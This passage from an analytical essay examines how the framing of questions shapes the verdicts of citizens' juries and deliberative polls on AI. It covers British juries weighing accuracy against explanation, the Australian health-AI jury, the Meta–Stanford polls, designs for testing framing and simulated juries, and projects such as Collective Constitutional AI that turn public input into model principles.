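The charge assumed that a system that explains itself will be less accurate. Many researchers believe this is often true, because complex models can capture patterns that simple ones miss. Others disagree, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and number of previous arrests, models that people can follow are often about as accurate as opaque ones.

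The ICO says the organisers acknowledged this dispute when they designed the juries, but that jurors needed a clear choice to show how much they valued explanations. The organisers therefore picked accuracy figures that made the three systems easy to tell apart, not figures measured on real systems. The ICO lists among the limitations the criticism that the choice given to jurors was a "false dichotomy". It adds that the juries arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about the systems' robustness. Van der Veer and colleagues also say that they assumed a trade-off, and that relatively simple models sometimes match complex ones in health care.

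One expert witness explained the trade-off, another argued for putting accuracy first, and a third argued for putting explanations first. In Barisione's terms, the jurors heard counterarguments within the organisers' frame, but no witness was assigned to present the counterframe that they could have both accuracy and explanations.

The votes are still informative if the premise is wrong, but much more so for some tasks than for others. Let *E* be the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that a juror would accept in return for a full explanation. System A is 20 points less accurate than system C, so someone who prefers A to C has an *E* above 20, and someone who prefers C to A has an *E* below 20. Now suppose that in reality an explanation costs only *g* points of accuracy. A juror should want the explanation whenever

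*E* > *g*.

If *g* is 2, everyone who chose system A still wants the explanation, because their *E* is above 20. Those who chose system C would want it if their *E* is 19 but not if it is 1, and we can't tell which from their votes. A smaller trade-off could therefore change votes for accuracy but not votes for explanation.

By this reasoning, the criminal justice verdict is fairly stable. Twenty-eight of the 36 jurors gave up accuracy to get at least a partial explanation, and they would have even more reason to want one if it meant giving up less accuracy. The kidney verdict is much less stable. Matching kidneys relies heavily on variables such as blood group and age, and Rudin thinks simple models often do well with this kind of data. Thirteen jurors said it was at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that gave one. At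 least ten of the thirteen must therefore have supported system C because they decided that 95 per cent accuracy mattered more.

Some jurors might have done without an explanation even if providing one did not reduce accuracy. They mentioned that organisations would save time and money, and that some patients would be too ill to take an explanation in. But the verdict does little to support a hospital buying an opaque system if an equally accurate one provides explanations.

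Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a legal right to an explanation in all circumstances may not match what citizens want, particularly where a good explanation would reduce accuracy. The votes support this conclusion only where explanations do reduce accuracy. The difference between tasks depends less on that premise. When a separate question asked how important it was for a person to receive an explanation, without mentioning accuracy, seventeen jurors said "very important" for criminal justice and only one did for kidneys.

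### Correct decisions and wrong ones

The systems' accuracy could also have been described as an error rate. A system that is 95 per cent accurate gets one decision in 20 wrong, and one that is 75 per cent accurate gets five in 20 wrong. This is equivalence framing, as in the hospital example where 999 patients in every thousand stay anonymous.

The ICO concedes that the wording may have led jurors to think about the majority who receive a correct decision. Some people from industry who discussed the findings with the ICO doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. That is plausible, since someone who suspects a mistake has an obvious reason to want an explanation.

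But describing the systems by their errors might have had the opposite effect. System C makes 27 per cent more correct decisions than system A, which sounds like a modest improvement, but system A makes five times as many mistakes, which sounds alarming. Error rates could therefore have increased support for the most accurate system, while a story about one misdiagnosed patient could have reduced it. Nobody gave different jurors different descriptions, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

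### The same choice in four countries

Researchers from Google and the market research firm Ipsos adapted the design for five workshops in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US in late 2019. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports what 60 people said about diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. Each workshop lasted three hours, including about an hour on AI and its trade-offs.

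The workshops can't independently test the premise, because the researchers borrowed it and sometimes exaggerated the trade-off to stimulate discussion. But they did widen the choice by including systems that offered a way to appeal or human oversight instead of an explanation. Participants also wanted "negotiability", the researchers' term for a decision-maker's ability to go beyond formal criteria when someone's circumstances call for it. They thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of this.

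Jurors who chose system A for criminal justice in 2019 may have wanted a person to listen to the offender more than they wanted a traceable set of rules. One Manchester group liked system A because it would involve more interaction with officers, who could take feelings and remorse into account. The list didn't include an accurate system that a person could overrule, so these jurors may have picked the closest option.

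### An open question in Australia

Australia's national jury on AI in health care considered under what circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, and did not have to choose between fixed options. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care*, report that 109 eligible people responded to 6,000 invitations, a rate of 1.8 per cent. Thirty took part, and 28 attended the final three-day meeting in Sydney.

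The jurors first spent 15 days online, where they watched recorded talks on what AI is, how screening and diagnosis work now, and the possible benefits and harms of AI. They also studied four cases and asked the speakers questions. In Sydney, they drafted recommendations in small groups, and the drafts went back and forth between the groups and the whole jury. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors. The final report had 15 recommendations under ten headings.

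| Subject | What the jury recommended |
|---|---|
| Charter | A charter for AI in health care, managed by an independent body with a chair from outside the health system and its investors |
| Benefits and harms | Continual checks that the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Fairness | Access to AI in health care as a universal right of Australians |
| Patients' rights | Guidelines that respect patients' values, culture and choices |
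| Clinical use | Training for staff before they use a system; clear directions from professional bodies; compulsory monitoring and reporting |
| Technical standards | Information for the regulator on a system's purpose, training data and flaws; performance at least equal to current practice |
| Data | Training data that represent Australia's diversity |
| Software | Encouragement for free and open-source software |
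| Evaluation | Independent assessment of research, normally with Australian data; transparent trials that reflect real clinical practice |
| Education | A fully funded programme to teach the community about AI in health |

Thirteen of the 15 were unanimous. Two jurors worried about extending the right of access beyond citizens and residents. Another objected to making diverse training data compulsory, because specialised data might serve some minority groups better.

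The Australian jury set conditions, while the British juries produced a ranking. A health department could use the Australian conditions to write rules for buying AI, but not to learn how much accuracy patients would give up for an explanation. It could learn that from the British votes for three particular systems, but it would learn little about who should monitor them.

The two results are compatible. The Australian jury's standard of performing at least as well as current practice would rule out system A, which was less accurate than a human expert, but allow both B and C. The jury also wanted open-source software, partly to make the technology "transparent in its inner workings". The Australians thus asked for both good performance and transparency, as one would expect when nobody had told them to choose. If forced to choose, they might have ranked the systems as the British jurors did.

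An open charge also makes it easier to agree, because jurors can add conditions until most objections disappear. Few people would vote against training doctors or checking for harm. The voting threshold strengthened this tendency, because a proposal needed the support of 24 of the 28 Sydney jurors, or 86 per cent, and one that 20 people wanted could not appear in the list. By that standard, the British verdicts on strokes and kidneys would just have qualified, but those on recruitment and criminal justice would not. The list is good evidence of what the jurors agreed on, but it doesn't show how divided they were about anything else.

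### Framing after an open charge

Under the criteria that Frost and colleagues adapted for juries, the question shouldn't lead people towards an answer, and the Australian charge comes close to meeting that standard. But the organisers still had to structure the discussion. In Sydney, jurors discussed the importance of the benefits, the importance of the harms, and how to respond to the potential for bias or unfair outcomes. Fairness became one of the two most frequent concerns in the recommendations. Its inclusion among the three discussion topics had steered jurors towards it, though they may well have raised it anyway, since unfair medical AI is an obvious worry.

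The study's researchers also provided most of the expertise. All four speakers were co-authors, and another co-author led the facilitation. The speakers reviewed drafts of each other's talks, which should have caught factual errors but could easily have missed any assumptions they shared.

The jurors went beyond the charge. The evidence and case studies covered screening and diagnosis, but many of the recommendations apply to all AI in health care. This shows some independence from the question, although it also means the jury made recommendations about uses it had heard less about. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that other case studies might have led to different judgements.

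Two British groups given similarly open questions reached similar conclusions. In 2018, 29 people from England and Wales considered the conditions, "if any", under which automated decisions are appropriate. In 2020, a council of 50 people in Bristol and Manchester discussed the acceptable use of biometric technologies, such as face recognition. According to Carter and colleagues, both groups emphasised independent evaluation, clear responsibility, consent and avoiding bias. The agreement across different organisers is encouraging, but these demands are general enough to suit almost any powerful technology, so they may reflect what people expect of institutions more than their views on diagnosis or face recognition in particular.

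### Deliberative polls with technology companies

Deliberative polls on AI involve far more people than juries do. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants in each country deliberated separately, in that country's language. This is one of the two polls in which Goyal and colleagues analysed changes of opinion.

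The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people, about a third of whom were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to an online weekend event and assigned another 1,502 to a control group, which only answered the questionnaires. Participants received a briefing that set out 38 policy proposals with arguments for and against. They discussed the proposals in small groups on Stanford's automated platform, then questioned panels of experts. An advisory committee had checked the briefing and supplied many of the experts.

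The table shows the percentage of participants in favour of five proposals before and after the weekend. In the first three, a chatbot would use someone's past conversations to improve their experience. The last two concern how people may use chatbots.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
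| Use them if the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Allow any legal use people want, whether or not they are informed | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |
| Allow any use people like, "including romantic relationships", if they are informed | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

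Support for using past conversations without telling people fell over the weekend of deliberation in all four countries. Afterwards, support was 40 to 50 percentage points higher when the proposal promised to inform users, a difference several times larger than the weekend's effect on any of the three versions. Letting users delete the history added another three to seven points. This is a reasonable response to a change in the policy, but it means that whoever writes the proposals can affect support far more than the deliberation does by including or omitting a safeguard.

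When a proposal doesn't mention a safeguard, people have to guess whether it applies. In Germany, 32 per cent in the end supported letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise interactions, compared with 58 per cent when the proposal added "with the permission of the user". The shorter version didn't say whether users would have given permission, and some people presumably assumed they would not have.

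### A test of framing inside the poll

The two proposals on how people use chatbots come close to an accidental test of emphasis framing. Anyone who would allow every legal use, even by uninformed people, should also accept legal romantic relationships between informed people and chatbots. Yet the proposal that named romance got much less support, even though it required users to be informed. It is not strictly a special case of the broader proposal, because only the broader one mentioned legal limits, and that phrase may have reassured people. Still, many supporters of the broader proposal probably weren't thinking of romance.

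If discussion makes people consider what a general principle implies, the gap between the two proposals should shrink. It fell from 24 to 10 points in Germany, from 20 to 10 in Spain and from 9 to 5 in the United States, but only from 28 to 26 in Brazil. However, the control group's answers also moved. On the 0-to-10 scale used to rate each proposal, the gap between the two average ratings narrowed relative to the controls by about 0.8 points in Germany and 0.4 in the United States, but widened by about 0.3 in Brazil and 0.2 in Spain. The poll therefore offers no consistent evidence that deliberation reduced the inconsistency.

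### What a control group adds

A jury's organisers usually know only how opinions changed between the start and the end. A deliberative poll's control group shows how much opinions would have changed without deliberation. For example, German participants became less willing to accept chatbots that seem human but don't tell users they are chatbots. Their average rating fell by 0.69 points, a statistically significant drop, but the control group's fell by about 0.50. Only the remaining 0.19 points could be due to the deliberation, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Ratings fell significantly in all four countries, but only Brazil's participants changed significantly more than the controls.

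Across 36 proposals, the change in participants' ratings differed significantly from the change in the controls' on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, 11 in Spain and four in the United States. In total, 30 of 144 comparisons were significant. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance, so the weekend probably changed some opinions. On most proposals, though, its effect was too small or uncertain to detect. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that an opinion that stays the same after people hear counterarguments is also worth knowing, but a stable opinion may only mean that the counterarguments in the briefing were weak or irrelevant.

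The control group was an imperfect comparison. Among those invited to deliberate, 39 per cent finished, compared with 74 per cent of controls, who only had to fill in a second questionnaire, and people who give up a weekend may differ from others. In Germany, the two groups' ratings already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the deliberation, when chance would produce about two. German participants began 1.1 points below the controls on romantic relationships, then moved upwards. Some of that shift may have been a return to more typical answers rather than an effect of the discussion.

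Controls also came from people who had expressed interest, so comparing them with participants can't show what uninterested people would have thought. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for age, sex and education and describe them as generalisable to each country's population, but the adjustment can't fully correct for an unusual interest in technology.

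### Later polls, up to 2026

In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The control group had 1,033 members, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants viewed agents positively but wanted control over them, and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if people couldn't see what was happening, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

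A year later, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in an "Industry-Wide Forum" of 503 people from India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports support for using agents on repetitive or low-risk tasks, and caution about complex medical and financial ones. Participants became more open to these with safeguards such as requiring the user's final approval. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it, not by guessing from their location or language.

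Academics and civil society groups checked that forum's briefing for balance, and some also answered participants' questions as experts, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The lab planned a wider forum with more companies for 2026.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The topics included health care, housing, work, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The poll is closer in subject to the 2019 British juries than the forums on chatbots are.

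### What larger samples can show

A bigger sample makes a verdict depend less on who happened to attend. Suppose 400 people deliberate in groups of ten, and the correlation between members of the same group is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so they provide about as much information as 210 independent people. The margin of error on a percentage near 50 would be about seven points. For one jury of 18 with the same correlation, it would be nearly 40 points.

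With many groups, researchers can also measure that correlation. Deliberative polls normally assign people to small groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start. If their opinions differ by more than chance would produce at the end, something in the conversations must have caused the extra difference. Researchers can get a usable estimate of this effect from forty groups, but not from two or three juries.

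Juries allow more time for each question than deliberative polls do. The British jurors had five days for one question, while the 2023 participants had a weekend for 38 proposals. After that weekend, fewer than half the participants in each country could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work.

The larger samples don't solve the problem of a shared briefing. Let *t* be the change that would have happened anyway, *b* the effect of the briefing and experts, and *d* the average effect of discussion. The participants' change, minus the controls' change, is

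(*t* + *b* + *d*) − *t* = *b* + *d*.

Comparing participants with the control group removes *t* but can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. Comparing small groups with each other also removes *b*, because they all had the same briefing. Neither comparison shows what would have happened with a different briefing.

The briefing clearly didn't determine every answer. Relative to the controls, Brazilian participants became more opposed to letting people secretly use AI in their relationships, while German participants became less opposed. The proposals were the same in both countries, so the difference must come from the participants, their discussions, the experts they heard or flaws in the comparison. But a briefing can move people in different directions and still leave out certain options.

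The forums' guiding questions all assumed that the technology would be used. In 2023 participants considered what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. In 2024 they discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", and in 2025 how people should use agents and where they see the most value. Participants could and did reject individual proposals, including chatbots that hide that they are AI, but adding more participants would not have removed the assumption from the questions.

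## How to test whether a verdict survives a change of framing

To test whether a different question would have changed a verdict, organisers need at least two groups, each given a different framing. They already have several ways to check the quality of a jury, but none involves comparing verdicts across framings.

### The existing checks

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) cover a process's design, the deliberation itself and its influence on policy. Under the one-sentence criterion for framing, evaluators decide whether the question was clear, unbiased and "non-leading", and whether the wider public could easily understand it. They can survey members and organisers and read the planning documents.

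CJCheck is a list of 17 things that a published account of a jury should include. Thomas, Sims and colleagues (2016), in *CJCheck Stage 1*, applied it to 38 studies of health juries and found that none reported all 17 and that the average was about nine. Thirty-four studies gave the charge, but only 17 explained how the organisers chose the experts, 17 described the facilitator's role and experience, and two made the experts' presentations available. These omissions are a problem for anyone who wants to rerun a jury with a different charge, because they have to reproduce everything else. Some organisers now use the list, including those of the 2023 Sydney and Melbourne juries, who published their answers as a *CJ-Check checklist*.

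The Deliberative Reason Index measures how consistently a group reasons. Before and after deliberating, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings, *r*, and the correlation between their rankings, *q*. Two people who see the issue alike should want similar policies, and two who see it differently should disagree about policy to a similar degree. The index is

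DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*r* − *q*| across all pairs).

Perfectly consistent answers score 1, and random answers score about 0. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, report that the score rose in 16 of 19 forums. In the jury on the Daintree road, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

Niemeyer and colleagues doubt that experts' framing explains these rises, because one framing would have to win over a group that had heard several perspectives. They also see nothing wrong with participants adopting an expert's framework after reflection. But the index is designed to leave out the content of the verdict. Suppose everyone on one jury thinks medical research matters most and ranks the policies identically, with an opt-out first. Everyone on a second jury, given a different charge, thinks confidentiality matters most and ranks the policies identically, with an opt-in first.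 All the correlations within each jury are 1, so both juries get a perfect score despite reaching opposite verdicts. Researchers also choose the statements, so a consideration they leave out can't affect the score.

The most thorough check is C-JuRI, the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework, in which Frost and colleagues turned the OECD criteria into 77 items. Evaluators look for evidence for each item in a juror questionnaire, transcripts and documents. In a trial on the Australian AI jury, they found supporting evidence for 67 items but saw room for improvement on 11 of them. The jury failed three items, all on disclosure. For example, the organisers had not told jurors who chose the evidence. One item, on algorithms, did not apply.

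Frost and colleagues added the other six items to the questionnaire after the trial, too late to put them to the jurors. These included whether the charge was biased, whether the facilitators had tried to influence jurors, and whether the evidence covered all the important information. The jurors had answered two questions about framing, but both were about clarity, and a clear question can still be leading.

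Three of the four evaluators had helped run the jury. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings depend on the evaluators' judgement and suggest bringing in an independent observer.

### Why a good process can still depend on its framing

Two juries could consider the hospital's plan to share its records but start from different questions. The first considers on what conditions, if any, the hospital should share records with researchers. The second considers who, if anyone, should see a patient's records apart from the staff treating that patient. Both questions are clear and allow a refusal. With good witnesses and fair facilitation, both juries could do well on every item in C-JuRI, yet the first might approve the plan by 13 votes to five and the second reject it by 11 to seven.

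Evaluators who saw only one of these juries would have no reason to doubt its verdict. Asking jurors whether the charge was biased would mostly catch blatantly biased wording.

### A direct test

A direct test would give randomly assigned juries different charges and keep everything else the same. Nobody appears to have run one with human jurors. There have been related experiments, but neither of the two below varied the charge. A 2014 randomised trial, which Thomas and colleagues reviewed, tested how a jury affected men's knowledge of prostate cancer screening and their intention to be screened. A Swedish project, Uppsala Speaks, prepared groups to deliberate in two ways and compared them with a control group that only answered the surveys. Niemeyer and colleagues report that reasoning scores rose more in the group with more team-building, and did not improve in the control group.

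The organisers would recruit one pool of people, using an invitation that revealed neither charge, since the wording might affect who volunteered. They would then randomly assign people to juries and juries to charges. Every jury would watch the same recorded witnesses, as in the 2021 British juries. Each facilitator would run equal numbers of juries under each charge, because otherwise a facilitator's influence could look like an effect of the wording.

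Jurors would answer their own charge first. Answers to two different questions are hard to compare, so everyone would then complete the same private questionnaire about the same policies. The organisers could compare the results on three levels:

- **Principle:** did most jurors under each charge allow the hospital to share records at all?
- **Conditions:** which safeguards did each jury demand? People who didn't know which charge a jury had received would check its report against a list drawn up in advance.
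- **Votes:** how far did support for each policy differ between the charges?

The number of juries required depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose that support is 60 per cent under one charge and 40 per cent under the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people required per charge is

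*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95,

if they all decide independently. For juries of 18 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect of 2.7 raises this to about 255 people, or 15 juries per charge. The full test would therefore take 30 juries and 540 people. The seven British repeat juries and the 12 other juries on health data add up to only 19.

Smaller groups reduce the total number of people needed because fewer people share each conversation. The table gives the number of groups required per charge, with the number of people in brackets. It includes other values of the correlation because nobody has a good estimate for juries.

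| People in each group | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 (180) | 15 (270) | 24 (432) |
| 12 | 13 (156) | 17 (204) | 26 (312) |
| 6 | 20 (120) | 24 (144) | 32 (192) |

These figures assume that researchers analyse each juror's private vote. If they recorded only whether each jury had a majority in favour, they would need about 25 juries of 18 per charge at a correlation of 0.1, because a narrow majority would count the same as a unanimous one. Detecting smaller effects also takes many more juries. A drop from 60 to 50 per cent, which could still decide a close vote, would require 58 per charge.

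Such numbers are feasible online, since the *Shaping Our Future* poll alone involved more than 100 groups. Goyal and colleagues explain that rooms on the Stanford platform belong to sets that share an agenda, and that each set can be configured separately. The organisers could give two sets differently worded charges. Each set would need its own expert sessions; otherwise people with one charge would hear questions prompted by the other.

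However, small groups may exaggerate the effect of framing on a jury. A consideration that 5 per cent of the public would raise unprompted has only a 26 per cent chance of coming up in a group of six, compared with 60 per cent in a jury of 18. Online groups also usually meet for hours rather than days. A framing effect in small groups would justify running the more expensive test with full juries, but it wouldn't show how large the effect on a jury would be.

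The same 30 or so juries could test the witness line-up and the style of facilitation as well as the charge. With two versions of each, there are eight combinations. Four juries for each combination makes 32, so 16 juries get each version of each factor. With this *factorial* design, researchers can estimate each factor's average effect without tripling the number of juries. They would need about four times as many juries to detect whether the charge matters more with one line-up than the other, for an effect of the same size. Each style would also need several facilitators, or the test would compare individual facilitators rather than styles.

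### Cheaper tests

A sponsor paying for a single jury can still test framing, most simply by printing the final question in two forms and randomly giving each form to half the jurors. Both halves would answer at the same moment, unlike in Manchester, and after the same discussion, so neither changes of mind nor differences between juries could explain a gap between them. But with nine jurors per form, even eight votes in favour on one form and three on the other would only just be a statistically significant difference. The test would also miss any influence the original charge had during the preceding days.

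Organisers could also let the jurors rewrite the charge after hearing the evidence, then have them vote on both versions. This could expose an assumption that jurors reject, such as the assumption in the Genoa debate that a new motorway was needed. It would do less to uncover considerations nobody in the room had thought of, and jurors who had spent two days with the original wording might change it very little.

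A data researcher and a privacy campaigner could each draft a charge to the jury, since opponents are better placed to find what a charge leaves out. An oversight panel could check both drafts for accuracy. If jurors reach the same verdict under both, neither side can easily blame the wording. The OECD guidelines recommend letting people with diverse views review the design, and asking them to draft the question goes further. Both sides might still overlook the same issue, such as who profits.

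Finally, the organisers could show the jury's recommendations and reasons to a new random sample of people, introduced by one of two charges, and ask whether they agree. People answering alone don't influence each other, so 95 people per version would be enough to detect a shift in agreement from 60 to 40 per cent. This would test whether people accept the verdict under another framing, but a jury that started from that framing might have written a different verdict.

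### Simulated juries

Language models can play the jurors for a tiny fraction of the cost. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) proposes using simulated deliberations to study framing effects without live participants. Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The case for using generative AI to run deliberation simulations*, suggest using them to train facilitators and advise on urgent policy questions, supporting human judgement rather than replacing it. *Simulating Open Democracy*, presented in April 2026, already uses "synthetic citizens" to test how institutional rules affect consensus. *A deliberation experiment* describes a small factorial study with panels of three, some of which include a sceptic about spending. It warns that simulated agents are models of discourse and not of people.

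The best test of that warning so far compares simulated deliberation with a real event, a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used six language models, and with each model created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents debated in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

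| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59% | 34–63% |
| After deliberation | 59% | 31–49% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping it. The models gave the real result correctly when asked directly, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the error.

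A simulation can get the level of support wrong and still measure a framing effect correctly if the error is the same under both framings, but other results make this hard to assume. Reading short summaries of the arguments shifted the agents' support by up to 28 percentage points, while the real panel's support moved by about two points after much fuller materials. Agents this sensitive to text would probably exaggerate the effect of rewording a charge. Jang and colleagues also had agents argue without seeing anyone else's contributions, and support ended within nine points of the level reached in debate. Such a simulation is therefore a poor way to test whether talking to other people weakens a framing effect.

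Simulated groups also contain too little disagreement. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) analysed 1,980 five-agent runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as human participants and justified their views about as well, but their starting views were only about a third as diverse. Their Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03 at best, compared with 0.10 for humans. Giving agents personas based on real participants' views made them more diverse than humans but did not improve the index, though that trial covered only three topics and two models. Newer models than Flechtner used are now available, but those used by Jang and colleagues had similar trouble representing the public.

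Jang and colleagues think simulations may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting opinion. Before the real jury meets, organisers could have agents debate under several charges, then search the debates for considerations missing from the briefing or witness list. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' arguments match those the public would raise. Flechtner observed that agents rarely challenged each other's basic framing, so organisers would probably have to supply rival framings themselves.

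## Using public deliberation to decide what values an AI should follow

In the deliberative polls run with Meta, participants answered questions about AI policy, and Meta could decide what to do with the answers. Other projects have tried to build public answers into a model's instructions. This takes six steps: organizers set a question, show people statements or cases to judge, choose a rule for counting agreement, edit the winning answers into written principles, train or prompt a model with them, and test the result.

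Collective Constitutional AI, a project by the AI developer Anthropic and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project, covers all six. It builds on Anthropic's method of training a language model from a list of written principles, called a constitution. A model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Developers then use these choices as training data. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project got its principles from 1,002 American adults instead of Anthropic's staff.

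Three other projects cover parts of this process. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot replies, and researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, interviewed 500 Americans to build a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation. At Google DeepMind, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group can agree on, with 5,734 people in the UK. It is meant to help people discuss politics, not to set an AI's values, but it automates the counting and editing that any such process needs.

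### Who sets the question

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Applicants worked on policy questions from a list that OpenAI provided, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), and the grants covered only how models behave. The list set the questions to be considered, as a charge does for a citizens' jury. It left out questions such as how to handle AI's economic impact, although OpenAI acknowledged that these might also benefit from public oversight.

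Participants in Collective Constitutional AI were told in the instructions that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and were asked to contribute some. On Polis, an online platform, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and added their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant.

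Statements classed as "irrelevant" included requests that a constitution could not deliver, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Classing them this way is sensible if the only aim is to train a model. But a citizens' jury can include a recommendation outside its charge in its report, as the Melbourne jury did when it wrote about the abuse of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, while Polis participants have no equivalent way to record an out-of-scope statement.

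The organisers also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier trials that included them had produced poor data. A jury would have tried to inform these people. Several teams funded by the OpenAI grants had a related problem recruiting participants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behave.

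### The statements and cases people judge

Polis needs "seed statements" to start with, and these are its closest equivalent to a jury's briefing. For Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers wrote 21, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. When they tried the process without any, participants were often confused and made suggestions outside its scope.

Huang and colleagues think the 21 seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because voters ended up with 275 statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. They did not test this by running the process with other seeds. Participants could not add a statement until they had cast 30 votes or run out of statements to vote on, so the first participants had to judge all the seeds before writing anything. Their statements then became examples for later participants.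 The final public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, which could reflect common values, the seeds' influence, or both.

Participants heard no witnesses and did not talk to each other. The process was closer to a survey in which respondents write many of the questions than to a jury. Huang and colleagues say that letting people deliberate might produce a more considered result.

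OpenAI asked people to judge cases instead of principles. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, chosen in advance because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, participants ranked four replies and explained their ranking. The researchers had generated three to cover a realistic range of opinion, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. These replies worked like the answer options in a jury's charge, because participants could not rank an approach that none of the four took, although they could describe what a good reply would contain. OpenAI lists the choice of prompts as a limitation because it shaped the feedback.

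The moral graph began with three deliberately divisive prompts. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a boy who refused to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. Participants chose a prompt, and a chatbot asked what an AI should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then wrote an editable "values card" summarising what mattered to them. Ninety-seven per cent of participants ended up with a card.

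The chatbot acted as a facilitator and applied a firm theory of what counts as a value. In the next stage, AI also served somewhat like a witness. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard only the case for the change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. One simple test would be to show half the participants an equally persuasive story in which someone moves in the opposite direction.

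### Counting agreement

Polis sorts participants into groups who vote alike. In Collective Constitutional AI it found two, with 708 and 386 members. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

If 86 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. If 95 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B agree with another statement, its score is only 0.67, even though about 86 per cent of all participants still agree with it. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

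*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The example suggests it is stricter, since a sizeable minority in either group can block a popular statement. The rule protects people from principles they dislike, but it doesn't help a principle that matters deeply to one group when the other is indifferent to it.

The organisers based the cut-off for public agreement on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution. That document contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to reduce the risk of training going wrong. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so fewer than half of the statements qualified. A constitution of 60 or 130 ideas would have been just as defensible in principle. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work test how sensitive the results are to choices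 like this.

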